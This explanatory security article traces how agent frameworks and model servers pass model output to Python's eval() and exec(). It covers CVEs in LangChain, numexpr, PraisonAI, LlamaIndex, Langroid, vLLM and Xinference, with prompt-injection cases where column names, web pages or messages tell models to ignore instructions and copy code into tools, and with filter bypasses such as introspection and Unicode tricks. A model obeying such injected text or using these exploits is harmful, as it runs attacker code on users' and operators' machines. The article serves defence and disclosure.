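# How eval, exec and ast.literal_eval in AI agents lead to remote code execution

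## What these functions do and how an agent reaches them

Many programming languages have functions that run text as code. Python has two, eval() and exec(), which programmers use to evaluate formulas, look up variables by name and run code that did not exist when they wrote the program. Security engineers call such a function a code execution primitive. Anyone who can influence the text passed to one can therefore influence what the machine does. Remote code execution is when an attacker uses this influence over a network to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine.

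AI agents are a new source of input to these functions. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the surrounding software carries them out. Developers often build agents on a framework, a software library such as LangChain or Semantic Kernel that connects the model to tools. The software may pass the model's output to eval() or exec(), and that output depends on what the model has read. Since 2023, researchers have reported flaws of this kind in several widely used frameworks, including LangChain and Semantic Kernel.

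### eval() and exec()

eval() evaluates one expression and returns its value. An expression is any piece of code that has a value, so `17 * 23` is an expression, and so is a comparison or a function call. exec() runs whole statements, such as imports, assignments, loops and function definitions, and returns no result. Python's *Built-in functions*, part of the language's official documentation, has the same warning over both: they execute arbitrary code, and calling them with untrusted input "will lead to security vulnerabilities".

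That warning is fairly new. In May 2024, DanielRuf pointed out that the documentation had no warning about unsafe use of either function (*New GitHub issue #118633 from DanielRuf*, 2024). A blog post about code injection caused by generative AI had prompted the request for a warning.

Limiting eval() to expressions is weak protection, because an expression can call functions. In Real Python's examples, eval() turns `2 + 2` into 4 and `sum([1, 2, 3])` into 6, and the second example is a function call. An import statement won't work inside eval(), but a call to Python's built-in function for loading modules will, because that call is an expression. Built-in functions are available to all Python code without an import, and another of them opens files.

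JavaScript also has an eval(), which runs a string as ordinary code according to 24 ways' *Don't be eval()*, and a Function constructor, which AgileConnection's *The Evils of Eval* treats as equivalent. Unlike Python's eval, ast.literal_eval reads only data such as numbers, strings and lists.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user asks an agent with a calculator tool, "What is 17 times 23?" OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps.

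1. The application sends the model the question, together with a description of each tool the model may use. The calculator's description gives its name, a line on its purpose and its one argument, a string called "expression".
2. The model replies with a tool call: structured text that names the calculator and gives `17 * 23` as the expression. The model has not run anything at this point.
3. The framework reads the tool call, finds the function with that name and hands it the string. The function passes the string to eval(), which returns 391.
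4. The framework sends 391 back to the model along with the conversation so far.
5. The model writes a sentence for the user with the answer in it.

In the third step, the application treats the text as a program. The model writes that text, even when the user seems to have dictated it. Albert (2024), in *Using a calculator tool with Claude*, built such a tool for Anthropic's models and printed the logs. When asked to multiply 1,984,135 by 9,343,116, the model removed the commas before it called the tool. It also wrote a slash when asked for one number "divided by" another.

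If the model writes `len("seventeen")` instead, a function that passes its argument straight to `eval()` returns 9, the number of letters in the word. The framework accepts the call because the argument is a string, as the tool's description requires. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes tool calls fit the declared format, but a format that allows any string doesn't limit what the string contains. When an argument has only a few legitimate values, such as units of temperature, the developer can list them and reject everything else, but nobody can list every sum in advance.

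Albert's calculator has a different safeguard, an allowlist, which lets through only listed characters. Before calling eval(), it deletes everything except digits, arithmetic operators, parentheses and decimal points. The filter reduces `sum([1, 2, 3])` to `(123)`, so the tool returns the wrong answer, 123, but no function runs. This seems a reasonable defence for arithmetic, though it still lets through a short chain of powers whose result would fill the computer's memory. Albert nevertheless calls using eval() "bad practice" and recommends ast.literal_eval or a mathematical parser for real products. Only the parser would work for a calculator, since ast.literal_eval cannot multiply.

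The filter works because arithmetic needs few characters. But a tool that searches hotel records or analyses a table needs letters, quotation marks and names, which are enough to write a program.

### Why the model's output is untrusted

Although the user in the example asked an innocent question, the model could still write something other than a sum, because it works from all the text in its context. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), a paper on tracking data through agents, defines the context at each step as all earlier inputs, outputs and reasoning joined together. The context therefore includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, a web page the agent opened and the results of earlier tool calls.

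Models don't reliably keep instructions and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. The resulting advice is to design the system as if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call.

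Prompt injection here means text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, defines it more broadly in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* as any prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways, including text that people can't see. The injection is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect when the agent reads it in a document, web page or other data. SC Media contrasts a user telling a chatbot to ignore its safety rules with an instruction hidden in a public source. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. With the calculator, a user might ask an agent to add up the prices on a web page, and the page might contain a sentence, which the user may never see, telling the agent to put a different expression into the calculator.

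Direct injection is a serious risk when the agent runs on someone else's machine, as a hosted chatbot does, and mostly pointless when it runs on the attacker's own laptop. Batchelder (2012) made a similar point in *Eval really is dangerous*, after a reader asked about settings files written in Python, which a program runs as it loads them. He replied that people who feed hostile code to a program on their own desktop delete their own files, whereas a web service lets anyone on the internet attack its server. Indirect injection puts a user's own laptop at risk too, because the hostile text comes from a stranger.

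*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect injection attempts against 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios covering tool calls, coding and computer use. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, and the organisers have kept repeating the contest; the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. The scenarios also covered many kinds of harm, so the figures don't measure how often an attacker gets code to run. But an attacker can usually try more than once. A 0.5% success rate means an average of one success in 200 attempts, and where the model's text reaches eval(), one success may be enough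 to run the attacker's code.

Security guidance now treats the model as untrusted. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* tells developers to treat the model like any other user and to check what it sends to the rest of the system. Its first example of the flaw is model output that goes straight into a system shell, exec() or eval(). In a May 2026 account of two flaws in its Semantic Kernel framework, Microsoft tells developers to assume an attacker controls any tool parameter the model can influence.

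A sink is the point in a program where outside data reaches a dangerous operation. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes language models as a new source of untrusted input for existing sinks. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.) *Ghost in the Agent* applies the word to whole tools, such as one that sends email or executes code. This is too coarse for eval(), because the call can be inside a tool whose name suggests only arithmetic or a hotel search, and a developer who reviews only the list of tools would miss it.

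The same paper distinguishes two ways hostile data can affect a tool call. Parts of the data may appear in the call, perhaps in altered form, or the data may influence the model's decision without any of its wording appearing there. In the web-page example, the page could contain an expression for the model to copy, or it could describe a goal and leave the model to write the expression. A check for copied text would catch only the first of these.

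### Why removing the built-ins is not enough

Developers who want to keep eval() often try to restrict the names that the text can use by passing a second argument, the globals dictionary, which maps names to values. If the dictionary gives "price" the value 40, `price * 2` evaluates to 80. An empty dictionary ought to leave the text with no names.

If the dictionary passed to eval() or exec() has no entry called `__builtins__`, Python adds one containing all the built-ins before it runs the text. This is why `eval("len('hotel')", {})` returns 5 even though the dictionary is empty. Python's *bpo-22057*, which clarified the documentation on this point, includes an example in which the text checks whether the empty dictionary it was given contains the built-ins, and the result is True. A developer who passes a dictionary of three approved functions therefore also gives the text access to every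 built-in, including the ones that open files and load modules. Batchelder shows that, with an empty dictionary, text that refers directly to Python's operating-system module fails, but text that first loads the module through a built-in succeeds.

Supplying the missing entry but leaving it empty makes `len('hotel')` fail with a name-not-defined error. For a long time people thought this was good enough. In *Beware eval()*, a 2001 message to a mailing list for people learning Python, Reilly recommended it as "fairly safe", reasoning that eval() accepts only expressions and the text would have no names to use.

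Even with the built-ins emptied, an expression can create a value without using any name, for example by writing `17` or `'hotel'`. Every value in Python has attributes, so `'hotel'.upper()` still returns "HOTEL". One of those attributes is the value's class, so `(17).__class__.__name__` still returns "int", the name of the class of whole numbers. This is introspection, a running program's ability to inspect its own objects, and it lets code move from any value to its class and on to other classes. Each class leads to its parent, and the chain ends at `object`, from which all other classes descend. Python can also list the classes derived from `object`, some of which can do far more than hold a number.

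Batchelder used this route to crash Python even with the built-ins removed. In a milder demonstration, the code found the class behind Python's quit command and used it to exit normally. An update to the essay shows how to recover the original built-ins, which undoes the restriction altogether. The classes an attacker can find depend on the program around the eval() call, and a large application has usually loaded many.

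Batchelder objected to these protections because they are blocklists, which admit anything they don't name, so one omission defeats them. The essay did suggest that banning double underscores might be enough, since the attributes in question have them in their names. A reader replied that an expression could assemble such a name from harmless pieces and pass it to a second eval() call. Another pointed out that this fails once the built-ins are removed, because eval() is one of them. That exchange was inconclusive, but *Python Security*, a set of notes on the language's weak points, lists a further problem. Python's string-formatting method can read attributes named inside a string, and a checker that examines the attributes in the code but treats strings as data can miss them.

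Python's developers have never promised that `eval()` keeps the built-ins out of reach. Heimes (2020), replying to the report *security hole in eval()*, said that the function makes no such guarantee. The documentation lacked a specific warning about this until 2026. That March, *Warn that overriding \_\_builtins\_\_ for eval is not a security mechanism* (StanFromIreland, 2026) proposed one because the existing text gave readers the impression that they could ignore the general warning. The maintainers merged it the next day.

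One contributor, picnixz, objected to the wording that vulnerabilities "will" follow, because that depends on where the input comes from. Batchelder argued for blunt language on the grounds that readers who need the warning won't understand the subtleties. The contributor's objection has some merit, because eval() is harmless on text that the programmer wrote, but it's a poor reason to use eval() in an agent, where a web page may have shaped the text. According to *Python Security*, an attacker who can run arbitrary Python code basically has full access to the system. It advises putting Python inside a sandbox, an environment meant to confine what running code can reach, rather than trying to build one within the language.

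### Three ways in

Text reaches eval() or exec() in agent software by three routes, and each calls for a different repair.

Some tools, such as the calculator and those that draw charts or analyse data, have the model write code that is meant to run. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses before release, counts running such code through exec() or eval() without enough isolation among its most serious and recurring findings. *Agent Audit* (2026), a paper on a tool that scans agent software for security flaws, lists an early case in LangChain's LLMMathChain, where a flaw allowed arbitrary code execution through exec() (CVE-2023-29374). Running code is the purpose of these tools, so the developer can't just delete the call and keep the feature. NVIDIA recommends that the application work out what the model intends and choose from a fixed set of permitted functions.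 If the code has to run, it should run in isolation.

In other tools the model supplies only a value, and the software pastes that value into code. Microsoft built a demonstration agent that finds hotels. The model supplied a city, and Semantic Kernel inserted it between quotation marks in a line of Python that compared it with each hotel's record, then ran the line with eval(). "Paris" works, but "L'Aquila" would cause an error in a line built this way, because Python would take the apostrophe for the closing quotation mark and try to read the remaining letters as code. An attacker can choose what comes after the quotation mark so that the line stays valid but does something else. A search tool can compare two pieces of text without eval(), so here the developer can remove the danger and keep the feature.

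An outsider can also reach eval() directly, without going through a model. *`eval` should not be a built-in function* (2023) describes a business web application that had to show a table whose name came from the web address. The programmer used eval() to fetch the variable with that name, so anyone who could load the page could put an expression in the address and have the server run it. Agent software that accepts requests over a network can have the same vulnerability. An attacker can exploit it without prompt injection, so training the model to refuse malicious instructions doesn't help. The developer has to remove eval() from the code that handles requests, or at least restrict who can send them.

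## Calculators and table-analysis tools that run Python written by the model

Early language models were bad at arithmetic, so developers soon gave them calculators. LangChain's calculator was called LLMMathChain, where a "chain" is a fixed series of steps around a call to a model. The model translated a word problem into a Python program, which LangChain ran with exec(). LangChain's original documentation, *LLM Math*, has an example that calculates 13 raised to the power of 0.3432. The model writes a short program that loads Python's math module and prints the result, and the chain returns about 2.41. The reason for this design appears in a sample prompt in the documentation, where the model is told that it can't do complex calculations, tends to make up precise but wrong answers, and now has Python to work with.

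Nothing limited the program to mathematics. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes how the company's red team ordered the model (OpenAI's text-davinci-003) to repeat a piece of code exactly, instead of asking it a maths question. The model did so, and LangChain ran the code, which listed the contents of a file. The design relied on the prompt to keep the model to mathematical code, but the user's text was part of the same prompt and could override it.

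Someone outside NVIDIA reported the flaw on LangChain's public GitHub page on January 30, 2023, and two more reports followed in February. LangChain still had no fix at the end of March, so NVIDIA requested a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), appeared on April 5. The flaw's severity score is 9.8 out of 10.

Sources disagree on when the vulnerability was repaired. MITRE lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected, while NVIDIA gives 0.0.141 as the repaired version. On July 10, a developer whose project used LangChain wrote in *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023) that there was still no official mitigation. NVIDIA's account is probably more reliable, because its team identified the last version on which its own attack worked.

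### A replacement that also called eval()

LangChain replaced exec() with numexpr, a Python library for numerical expressions, so the model could no longer submit a program of several statements. In the fixed code, the model writes one line, such as `37593**(1/5)` for the fifth root of 37,593, and the chain passes it to numexpr's evaluate() function with an empty dictionary of global names and the values of pi and e.

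Numexpr, however, calls eval() on the text it receives. David Cooke wrote the library in the late 2000s to speed up calculations on large arrays of numbers, where the programmer normally writes the expression. The danger of passing it text from anyone else was public long before LangChain's fix. In *Document that it's not safe to use evaluate() with user inputs*, Dobatymo (2018) used evaluate() to crash Python, citing Batchelder's essay on eval(), and asked for a warning in the documentation.

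The request came up again in July 2023, when corgeman (2023) showed in *Warn that evaluate() should not be used on user input* that an expression could start another program on the computer. The expression began with an empty tuple and used introspection to find a class that launches programs. LangChain's empty dictionary does not block an expression like this.

NumExpr's maintainer, robbmcleod, responded with a filter that checks the text before eval() runs it. The first draft rejected semicolons, colons, opening square brackets and double underscores. He later banned all attributes except those for the real and imaginary parts of a complex number. The filter came out in version 2.8.5. NumExpr's *Release Notes* explain that the library calls eval() and that many projects seemed to be using it on text from users.

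On August 7 another user, jan-kubena, got past the filter. Python treats some unusual Unicode characters as ordinary letters, but the filter looked only for ordinary letters after a dot, so an attribute name beginning with a small raised "b" passed. The demonstration harmlessly counted the ones in the binary form of 4, but it reached an attribute the filter was supposed to block. jan-kubena suggested that the filter list the two permitted attributes instead of the forbidden characters. robbmcleod tightened the check in the next version, but found a full allowlist considerably harder to write as a text pattern.

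The filter also rejected legitimate input. Pandas, the main Python library for working with tables, uses NumExpr for some of its searches. A search on a column called "Mass (kg)" stopped working because pandas rewrites such names with double underscores. Numbers in scientific notation failed too. NumExpr loosened the rules over several releases, and version 2.8.6 added an environment variable that can change the filter's default to off. LangChain's calculator uses the default, so anyone who set that variable to fix pandas would also have turned off the filter for a calculator in the same program.

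In the thread that corgeman started, newville, who maintains a competing evaluator, argued that text patterns can only approximate Python's grammar and that numexpr should use Python's own parser instead. That parser turns code into a syntax tree, in which a program can examine each operation separately. numexpr's maintainer, robbmcleod, had already done this in an unfinished version 3 but had no time to move the work to the current version. He maintained the library in his spare time, didn't use it professionally and had repeatedly tried to discourage people from giving it user input, which he thought it was never meant to handle.

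He also said he found it very hard to see a way past the revised filter. The thread continued until February 2024, and nobody in it posted an expression that got past the filter and ran a program. This is only weak evidence that the filter is secure, since people with a working attack don't always publish it.

LangChain's calculator got a second CVE in the meantime. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), dated September 1, covers arbitrary code execution in LangChain 0.0.245 through numexpr's evaluate(). The patch, in version 0.0.308, made numexpr an optional dependency, which reduced exposure for people who never used the calculator because they no longer had to install the library. The calculator still passes the model's text to numexpr, so its safety depends on which version of numexpr is present and whether the filter is on. If the library is missing, LangChain shows an error with instructions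 to install it but no minimum version.

Developers disagreed about which project was at fault. A numexpr user whose automated checks kept flagging the library thought the real vulnerability was in LangChain, because any application that passes strangers' text to eval() is unsafe, whichever library makes the call. That seems mostly right, but LangChain's developers would have been more likely to notice the problem if numexpr had documented it when Dobatymo asked in 2018.

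In October 2023, LangChain added another calculator with the same weakness. LLMSymbolicMathChain, which was meant for algebra, passed its text to a function in the sympy library that also uses eval(). cve.yack.one's *Langchain Experimental* lists the resulting vulnerability, published in September 2024, with a score of 9.8. A developer who searched LangChain's calculator code for eval() would have missed both problems, because each call was inside another library.

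LangChain's current reference page, *LLMMathChain*, lists the chain as deprecated, with removal scheduled for version 2.0.0. The sample replacement calculator on that page still calls numexpr with the same empty dictionary.

### PraisonAI's example agent

In 2026 an unprotected calculator turned up in an official example from PraisonAI, a framework for building teams of agents. The example gives a research assistant two tools, a web search and a function called calculate(). calculate() passes its argument to eval() with no filter or restricted dictionary, so the argument can use every Python built-in.

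The example also puts the assistant on a network through A2A, a protocol that lets agents send each other requests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-478*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how a stranger's message can lead to a call to eval(). The server listens on 0.0.0.0, which means all of the machine's network connections, so other computers may be able to reach it. The example sets no access token, and without one PraisonAI skips the authentication check instead of refusing requests. Anyone who can reach the server can therefore send the agent a message. The model may respond by writing a tool call, and the framework passes the expression in that call to eval().

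The people who reported the flaw tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and let it decide whether to use a tool. They presented their request as a security test by the repository's owner and asked the model to pass an expression to the calculator unchanged. The model complied, and the expression wrote a marker file on the server. In a separate control, a scripted stand-in for the model always made the tool call, which confirmed that eval() would run whatever reached it. The test with the real model is better evidence of the danger because it shows that the model would cooperate, but one successful run doesn't show how often the attack would work.

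The report doesn't claim that every A2A server allows remote code execution, since a server that requires a token or has only harmless tools lacks part of the attack chain. Without a token, strangers could also read other users' messages and cancel their tasks, but they could run programs only if the agent had a tool like calculate(). Requiring a token wouldn't have made the calculator safe, because the assistant searches the web and could pick up an indirect injection there.

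PraisonAI keeps a list of dangerous tools, but calculate() wasn't on it. The report recommends treating any tool that can run code as dangerous, even if its name isn't on the list. That would be an improvement, although someone would still have to read each function's code to find out what it can do.

NVD's *CVE-2026-47391*, the US government's record of this flaw, names the calculate() function and the unauthenticated server. OSV's *CVE-2026-47391* (2026) classifies the flaw as both missing authentication and eval injection, and lists version 4.6.40 as the fix. The reporters had recommended replacing eval() with an arithmetic parser, accepting connections only from the same machine by default, and refusing to start on a public address without a token. Any of the three would stop the attack they demonstrated, but only the parser removes the unsafe eval() call. OSV's entry doesn't specify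 which of these changes version 4.6.40 includes. Upgrading the package doesn't change code that developers have already copied from the example into their own projects.

### LlamaIndex and the instruction in a column name

A small parser can handle arithmetic, but questions about tables require more operations. Finding which region had the highest average sales last spring requires selecting rows, grouping them, taking averages and comparing the results. PandasQueryEngine, a component of LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, has the model write the code for these steps. If a user asks for the average price, the model might write `df['price'].mean()`, where `df` is the table.

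The engine sends the model the user's question and the first few rows of the table, and the model replies with Python code. The engine passes the last statement, which should produce the answer, to a function called safe_eval(), and any earlier statements to safe_exec(). These functions are wrappers around eval() and exec() that are meant to make them safe.

According to HiddenLayer's *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024), an advisory from an AI security company, both wrappers check the code for forbidden actions before running it and allow imports from only nine modules. Three of these (math, time and datetime) come with Python. The other six are pandas, two libraries for numerical and scientific work, and three for drawing charts.

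The list permits whole modules, including pandas, which has functions that load and save files. One of them, read_pickle(), opens files in pickle, a format Python uses to save objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions, so opening a stranger's file may run the stranger's code. The function also accepts a web address, so an attacker can put a pickle file on a website and get the model to write one line that loads it. The wrapper allows that line because pandas is on the list and the harmful code is in the file. Other pandas functions that the wrappers allow could read or overwrite files on the user's machine.

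The attack uses pandas as its developers intended, without introspection or a forbidden import, so the flaw is hard to fix. LlamaIndex could block read_pickle(), but someone would then have to check all six outside libraries for other functions that load code or access files, and repeat the check whenever one of the libraries changed. Allowing only a shorter list of individual functions would be safer, but the engine could then answer fewer questions.

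The attacker also has to get an instruction to the model. In HiddenLayer's example, the instruction is the column name in a table with one column and one empty cell. In that name, the attacker tells the model that there is no table, supplies a line of code to return word for word, and asks the model to disregard the user's question. Someone who downloads such a table and asks an ordinary question about it has no reason to suspect anything. The engine always sends the column names but only the first rows, so an instruction in the five-hundredth row wouldn't normally reach the model. The advisory doesn't report how often models followed the instruction.

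HiddenLayer found that LlamaIndex's Evaporate component, which extracts facts such as dates or prices from a collection of documents, is less guarded. The model reads some of the text and writes a Python function to extract the required field. LlamaIndex then runs the function on each document with exec(), without the safe wrappers. HiddenLayer's *Exec on untrusted LLM output leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024) describes how a web page in the collection could include a statement that the preceding text was irrelevant, along with a different function for the model to copy. Evaporate stops the function after one second but doesn't restrict what the code can do in that time.

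### Langroid's three repairs

Langroid, another Python framework, has a similar component called TableChatAgent. The model answers questions by calling a tool named pandas_eval with an expression for Langroid to evaluate. TableChatAgent had three CVEs between May 2025 and July 2026, two of which concern gaps in protections that Langroid's developers had added.

The earliest vulnerability, CVE-2025-46724, was the simplest. TableChatAgent evaluated the model's expression without checking it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-381* (2026), a user could ask the agent to evaluate an expression that started from pandas and followed its attributes to Python's operating-system module, which pandas had loaded. The expression needed none of Python's built-ins, only pandas, which the tool required. OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) lists the publication date as May 20, 2025. Version 0.53.15 added a filter,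 on by default, and several warnings in the documentation. The advisory describes the filter as a measure against "the most common attack vectors".

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026), dated February 2, records a way around the filter less than nine months after it was introduced. The filter allowed only certain table methods and checked the values passed to them. But when one of its checks found an unacceptable value, it mistakenly returned False instead of raising an error to stop the evaluation. The filter also failed to block the double-underscore attributes that introspection relies on.

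OSV's *PYSEC-2026-383* (2026) explains how the reporter combined these mistakes. The expression stored code as text in a column name. It then got eval() through the table's attributes and passed it to a permitted method for grouping rows. That method accepts a function and applies it to the labels it is grouping, so pandas itself called eval() on the column name. Langroid fixed this in version 0.59.32.

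The most recent flaw, CVE-2026-54769, involves a misunderstanding of eval(), which can take separate dictionaries for global and local names. Langroid passed its variables, including the table, as globals and left the locals empty. Python still added the built-ins to the globals, so the empty locals did not restrict the code as they might appear to.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2581* (2026) includes a test in which a message told an agent using a DeepSeek model to ignore its earlier instructions and put a particular expression into the tool. The agent did so, and the expression created a file on the machine. The same eval() call appears in Langroid's VectorStore, a component for searching documents. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-56063* (2026) lists the publication date as July 6 and the severity as 10.0, the highest possible score.

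The attack behind that score works only if the developer has set `full_eval` to `True`. Since the 2025 filter was on by default, this option appears to turn it off. If so, the developers affected had already chosen to run unfiltered code, and the filter they turned off had never worked. The original flaw scored slightly lower, at 9.8, but it affected agents with the default settings. A CVSS score measures how much damage an attack could do once its conditions are met, not how many installations meet them.

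OSV lists 0.65.2 as the fixed version but doesn't describe the change. Emptying the built-ins would stop the expression used in the test, but would not by itself stop one like the 2025 expression, which reached the operating system through pandas. An agent that analyses tables needs pandas, so a lasting fix has to either control which parts of the library an expression can reach or run the code somewhere it can do little harm.

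### The maintainers' case

The frameworks' developers could reasonably argue that these tools were advertised as running code. When HiddenLayer reported the problem with safe_eval() on June 6, 2024, LlamaIndex replied the same day. Its security policy exempted everything in its experimental package from CVEs because the risk was already known, and the documentation and code told users to take precautions in production. The policy also exempted Evaporate because it clearly used exec(). A comment in Evaporate's code reads, "There are definitely security holes with this approach, use with caution."

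LangChain took a similar position a year earlier. In *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*, LangChain (2023) announced a separate package for its riskier components. It explained that the framework had begun as highly experimental, and that some of the uses with security concerns were also pushing the limits of what was possible. LangChain moved every component that had raised a CVE into the new package, which made the risk easier to see and kept the dangerous parts out of the main package. The components themselves were no safer, since LangChain's notes on the move promised "Zero changes to functionality".

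One affected component was PALChain, which also has the model write a Python program to solve a problem. In July 2023 LangChain's contributors were discussing a patch that would forbid imports, block exec() and eval(), and limit how long the code could run. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* supported the patch as an extra layer of defence but warned that it wouldn't eliminate the vulnerability, and argued for a proper sandbox in the longer term. By October PALChain had a new CVE, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) explains that the earlier fix had not blocked one way of importing a module.

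Warnings are a fair answer when a developer installs a tool that plainly runs code and then connects it to the internet. They are less convincing for LlamaIndex's wrappers, because a developer could reasonably assume that a function called safe_eval() is safe. They also don't reach the person who opens a downloaded table in an application that someone else built.

Exempting a package from CVEs can also leave developers unaware of its flaws, because many learn about flaws through automatic alerts. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* describes how its author first heard about PALChain from a GitHub email that a CVE had triggered. In the numexpr thread, another developer reported that a security checker was blocking his builds until the library had a fix. Developers who used LlamaIndex's experimental package would have received no such alert about safe_eval(), so they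 had to find the warning in the documentation themselves.

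## Programs that used eval to read the model's tool calls

vLLM and Xinference, two open-source programs for running language models, used eval() to turn the text of a tool call into lists, numbers and other values. Unlike calculators and table-analysis tools, which call eval() to run the model's code, they only needed to read data. Calling eval() did that in one line, but it also let an attacker who could influence the text run code before the agent received the tool call.

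### What a tool-call parser does

An organisation that runs a language model on its own machines needs a model server, a program that loads the model and answers requests over a network. An agent sends the server a conversation and a list of tools, and needs any tool call returned in a structured format. The model produces only text, so the server uses a tool-call parser to find the call in the text, extract the function's name and arguments, and convert them into that format.

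The application that calls the server is supposed to run the function, not the server. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, a guide to its serving software, describes a server as returning arguments "for your application to execute". vLLM's *Tool Calling* also makes the caller responsible for handling the calls.

Each model family writes tool calls in its own format, so the operator has to choose a parser that matches the model. According to NVIDIA's list of formats, Qwen2.5 uses JSON (a common text format for data), Gemma 4 uses its own format, and Llama 4 uses Python's list syntax. EasyDeL, a library for training and serving models, has a parser for the Python lists of function calls that Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 write. In this format, a hotel search might look like `[find_hotels(city="Paris", nights=3)]`, which is valid Python.

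Even when a model writes only data, the data often looks like Python. For example, it may write a list of hotel amenities as `['pool', 'parking']`. Python's JSON reader, `json.loads()`, rejects this because JSON requires double quotation marks. It also rejects Python's `True` and `None`, which JSON spells `true` and `null`. `eval()` reads all of these correctly, so a developer who tests it with ordinary requests will see nothing wrong.

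### vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder

Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes a tool call with markup tags around the function's name and each argument. The arguments are plain text without quotation marks, so a 3 could be a number or a piece of text. The parser has to look up the type that the agent declared for that argument.

The source code of vLLM 0.10.0 shows how the parser used these types. A hotel tool might take a city (a string), a number of nights (an integer), a yes-or-no choice of breakfast (a boolean) and a list of amenities (an array). The parser would leave the city as it was, convert the nights with Python's int() and compare the breakfast text with "true". None of these steps can run code. For an "object", JSON's term for a set of named values, the parser tried json.loads() and, if that failed, eval(). It passed values of any type it didn't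 recognise, including "array", straight to eval().

If the model wrote `sorted(['pool', 'gym'])` for the amenities, the server would run Python's sorted() function and send the agent a list with "gym" before "pool". Nothing in the list would show that a function had produced it. The parser called eval() without a restricted dictionary, so the text could use any of Python's built-ins. For objects, the parser tried JSON first, but an attacker could still reach eval() by writing something that wasn't valid JSON.

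Using eval() this way could also corrupt legitimate data. If a developer gave an argument the nonstandard type "date" and the model wrote `2017-10-10`, eval() would treat the hyphens as minus signs and the agent would receive the number 1997.

vLLM (2025) published an advisory on August 20, 2025, for what became CVE-2025-9141. It lists three conditions for reaching the eval() call:

- The operator has turned on automatic tool calling.
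- The operator has selected the Qwen3-Coder parser.
- A tool has a parameter whose type is "not explicitly defined or recognized".

The launch command in the *Qwen3-Coder Usage Guide* turns on tool calling and selects this parser, so anyone who followed the guide with an affected version met the first two conditions. Many tools also met the condition about types, because they take lists, and "array" is the standard JSON name for a list. The advisory is slightly wrong about parameters with no declared type. The code treated them as strings, which was harmless.

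Each request to the server includes its own list of tools, so an attacker with access could declare a tool with an array parameter and ask the model to copy an expression into it. An attacker without access could try indirect prompt injection against someone else's agent, if one of its tools had an array parameter. The code would then run on the model server, which may be a different machine from the agent's and may serve many other users.

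The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* explains that it would have been critical if the attacker hadn't needed valid login credentials. But vLLM requires a key only if the operator sets one, and the guide's launch command doesn't set one. A server started with that command would accept requests from anyone who could reach it, unless something else on the network blocked them.

When ranpox (2025) submitted the parser on July 22, 2025, Google's automated reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, commented that using eval() on model output was a critical vulnerability because users can influence what the model writes. It recommended removing the call and pointed out that the parser would still work, since it already returned the original text when every conversion failed. A maintainer, simon-mo, merged the code the same day "to unblock model usage". The released version includes the narrower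 error handling that the reviewer also suggested, but it still uses eval().

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) lists 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 as the affected versions and 0.10.1.1 as the fix, so the flaw lasted about a month. vLLM has since rewritten the parser. According to the vLLM documentation, the new parser collects each argument as text and builds a JSON object from the results.

Upgrading vLLM doesn't repair every copy of the old parser, because operators can load a parser from a separate file and people share such files alongside models. One copy, *qwen3coder_tool_parser.py*, comes with the zen-coder model. It tries json.loads() on arrays as well as objects, then falls back on ast.literal_eval, which a code comment describes as "safer".

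### Xinference's parser for Llama 3

Xinference had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-61539, that required fewer conditions to exploit. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-61539* (2026) lists its publication date as August 21, 2026, a year and a day after vLLM's advisory.

The Llama 3 parser expected the model to write the tool call as a Python dictionary, and Xinference passed the model's output to eval() to convert it (Hatagale, 2026, *CVE-2026-61539*). vLLM's parser had evaluated only single arguments of certain types, but Xinference evaluated the whole output, so the model didn't have to pick a tool or write anything that resembled a tool call. An attacker could include a tool that did nothing in the request, so that the server would use the parser, and tell the model to reply with only an expression.

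According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-61539*, when a chat request included a list of tools, the code processed the model's answer with one of two functions, both of which used eval(). The functions were in separate files, so fixing only the parser would have left the other eval() call in place.

Xinference gave eval() empty dictionaries of global and local names, perhaps in an attempt to restrict it, but this still left the built-ins available.

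By default, Xinference's chat interface required no login, so anyone who could reach the server could attempt the attack. The flaw scored the maximum of 10, compared with 8.8 for vLLM's, partly because it needed no login and partly because the damage was judged able to spread beyond Xinference itself. Hatagale doesn't report how often a model would repeat the expression as told.

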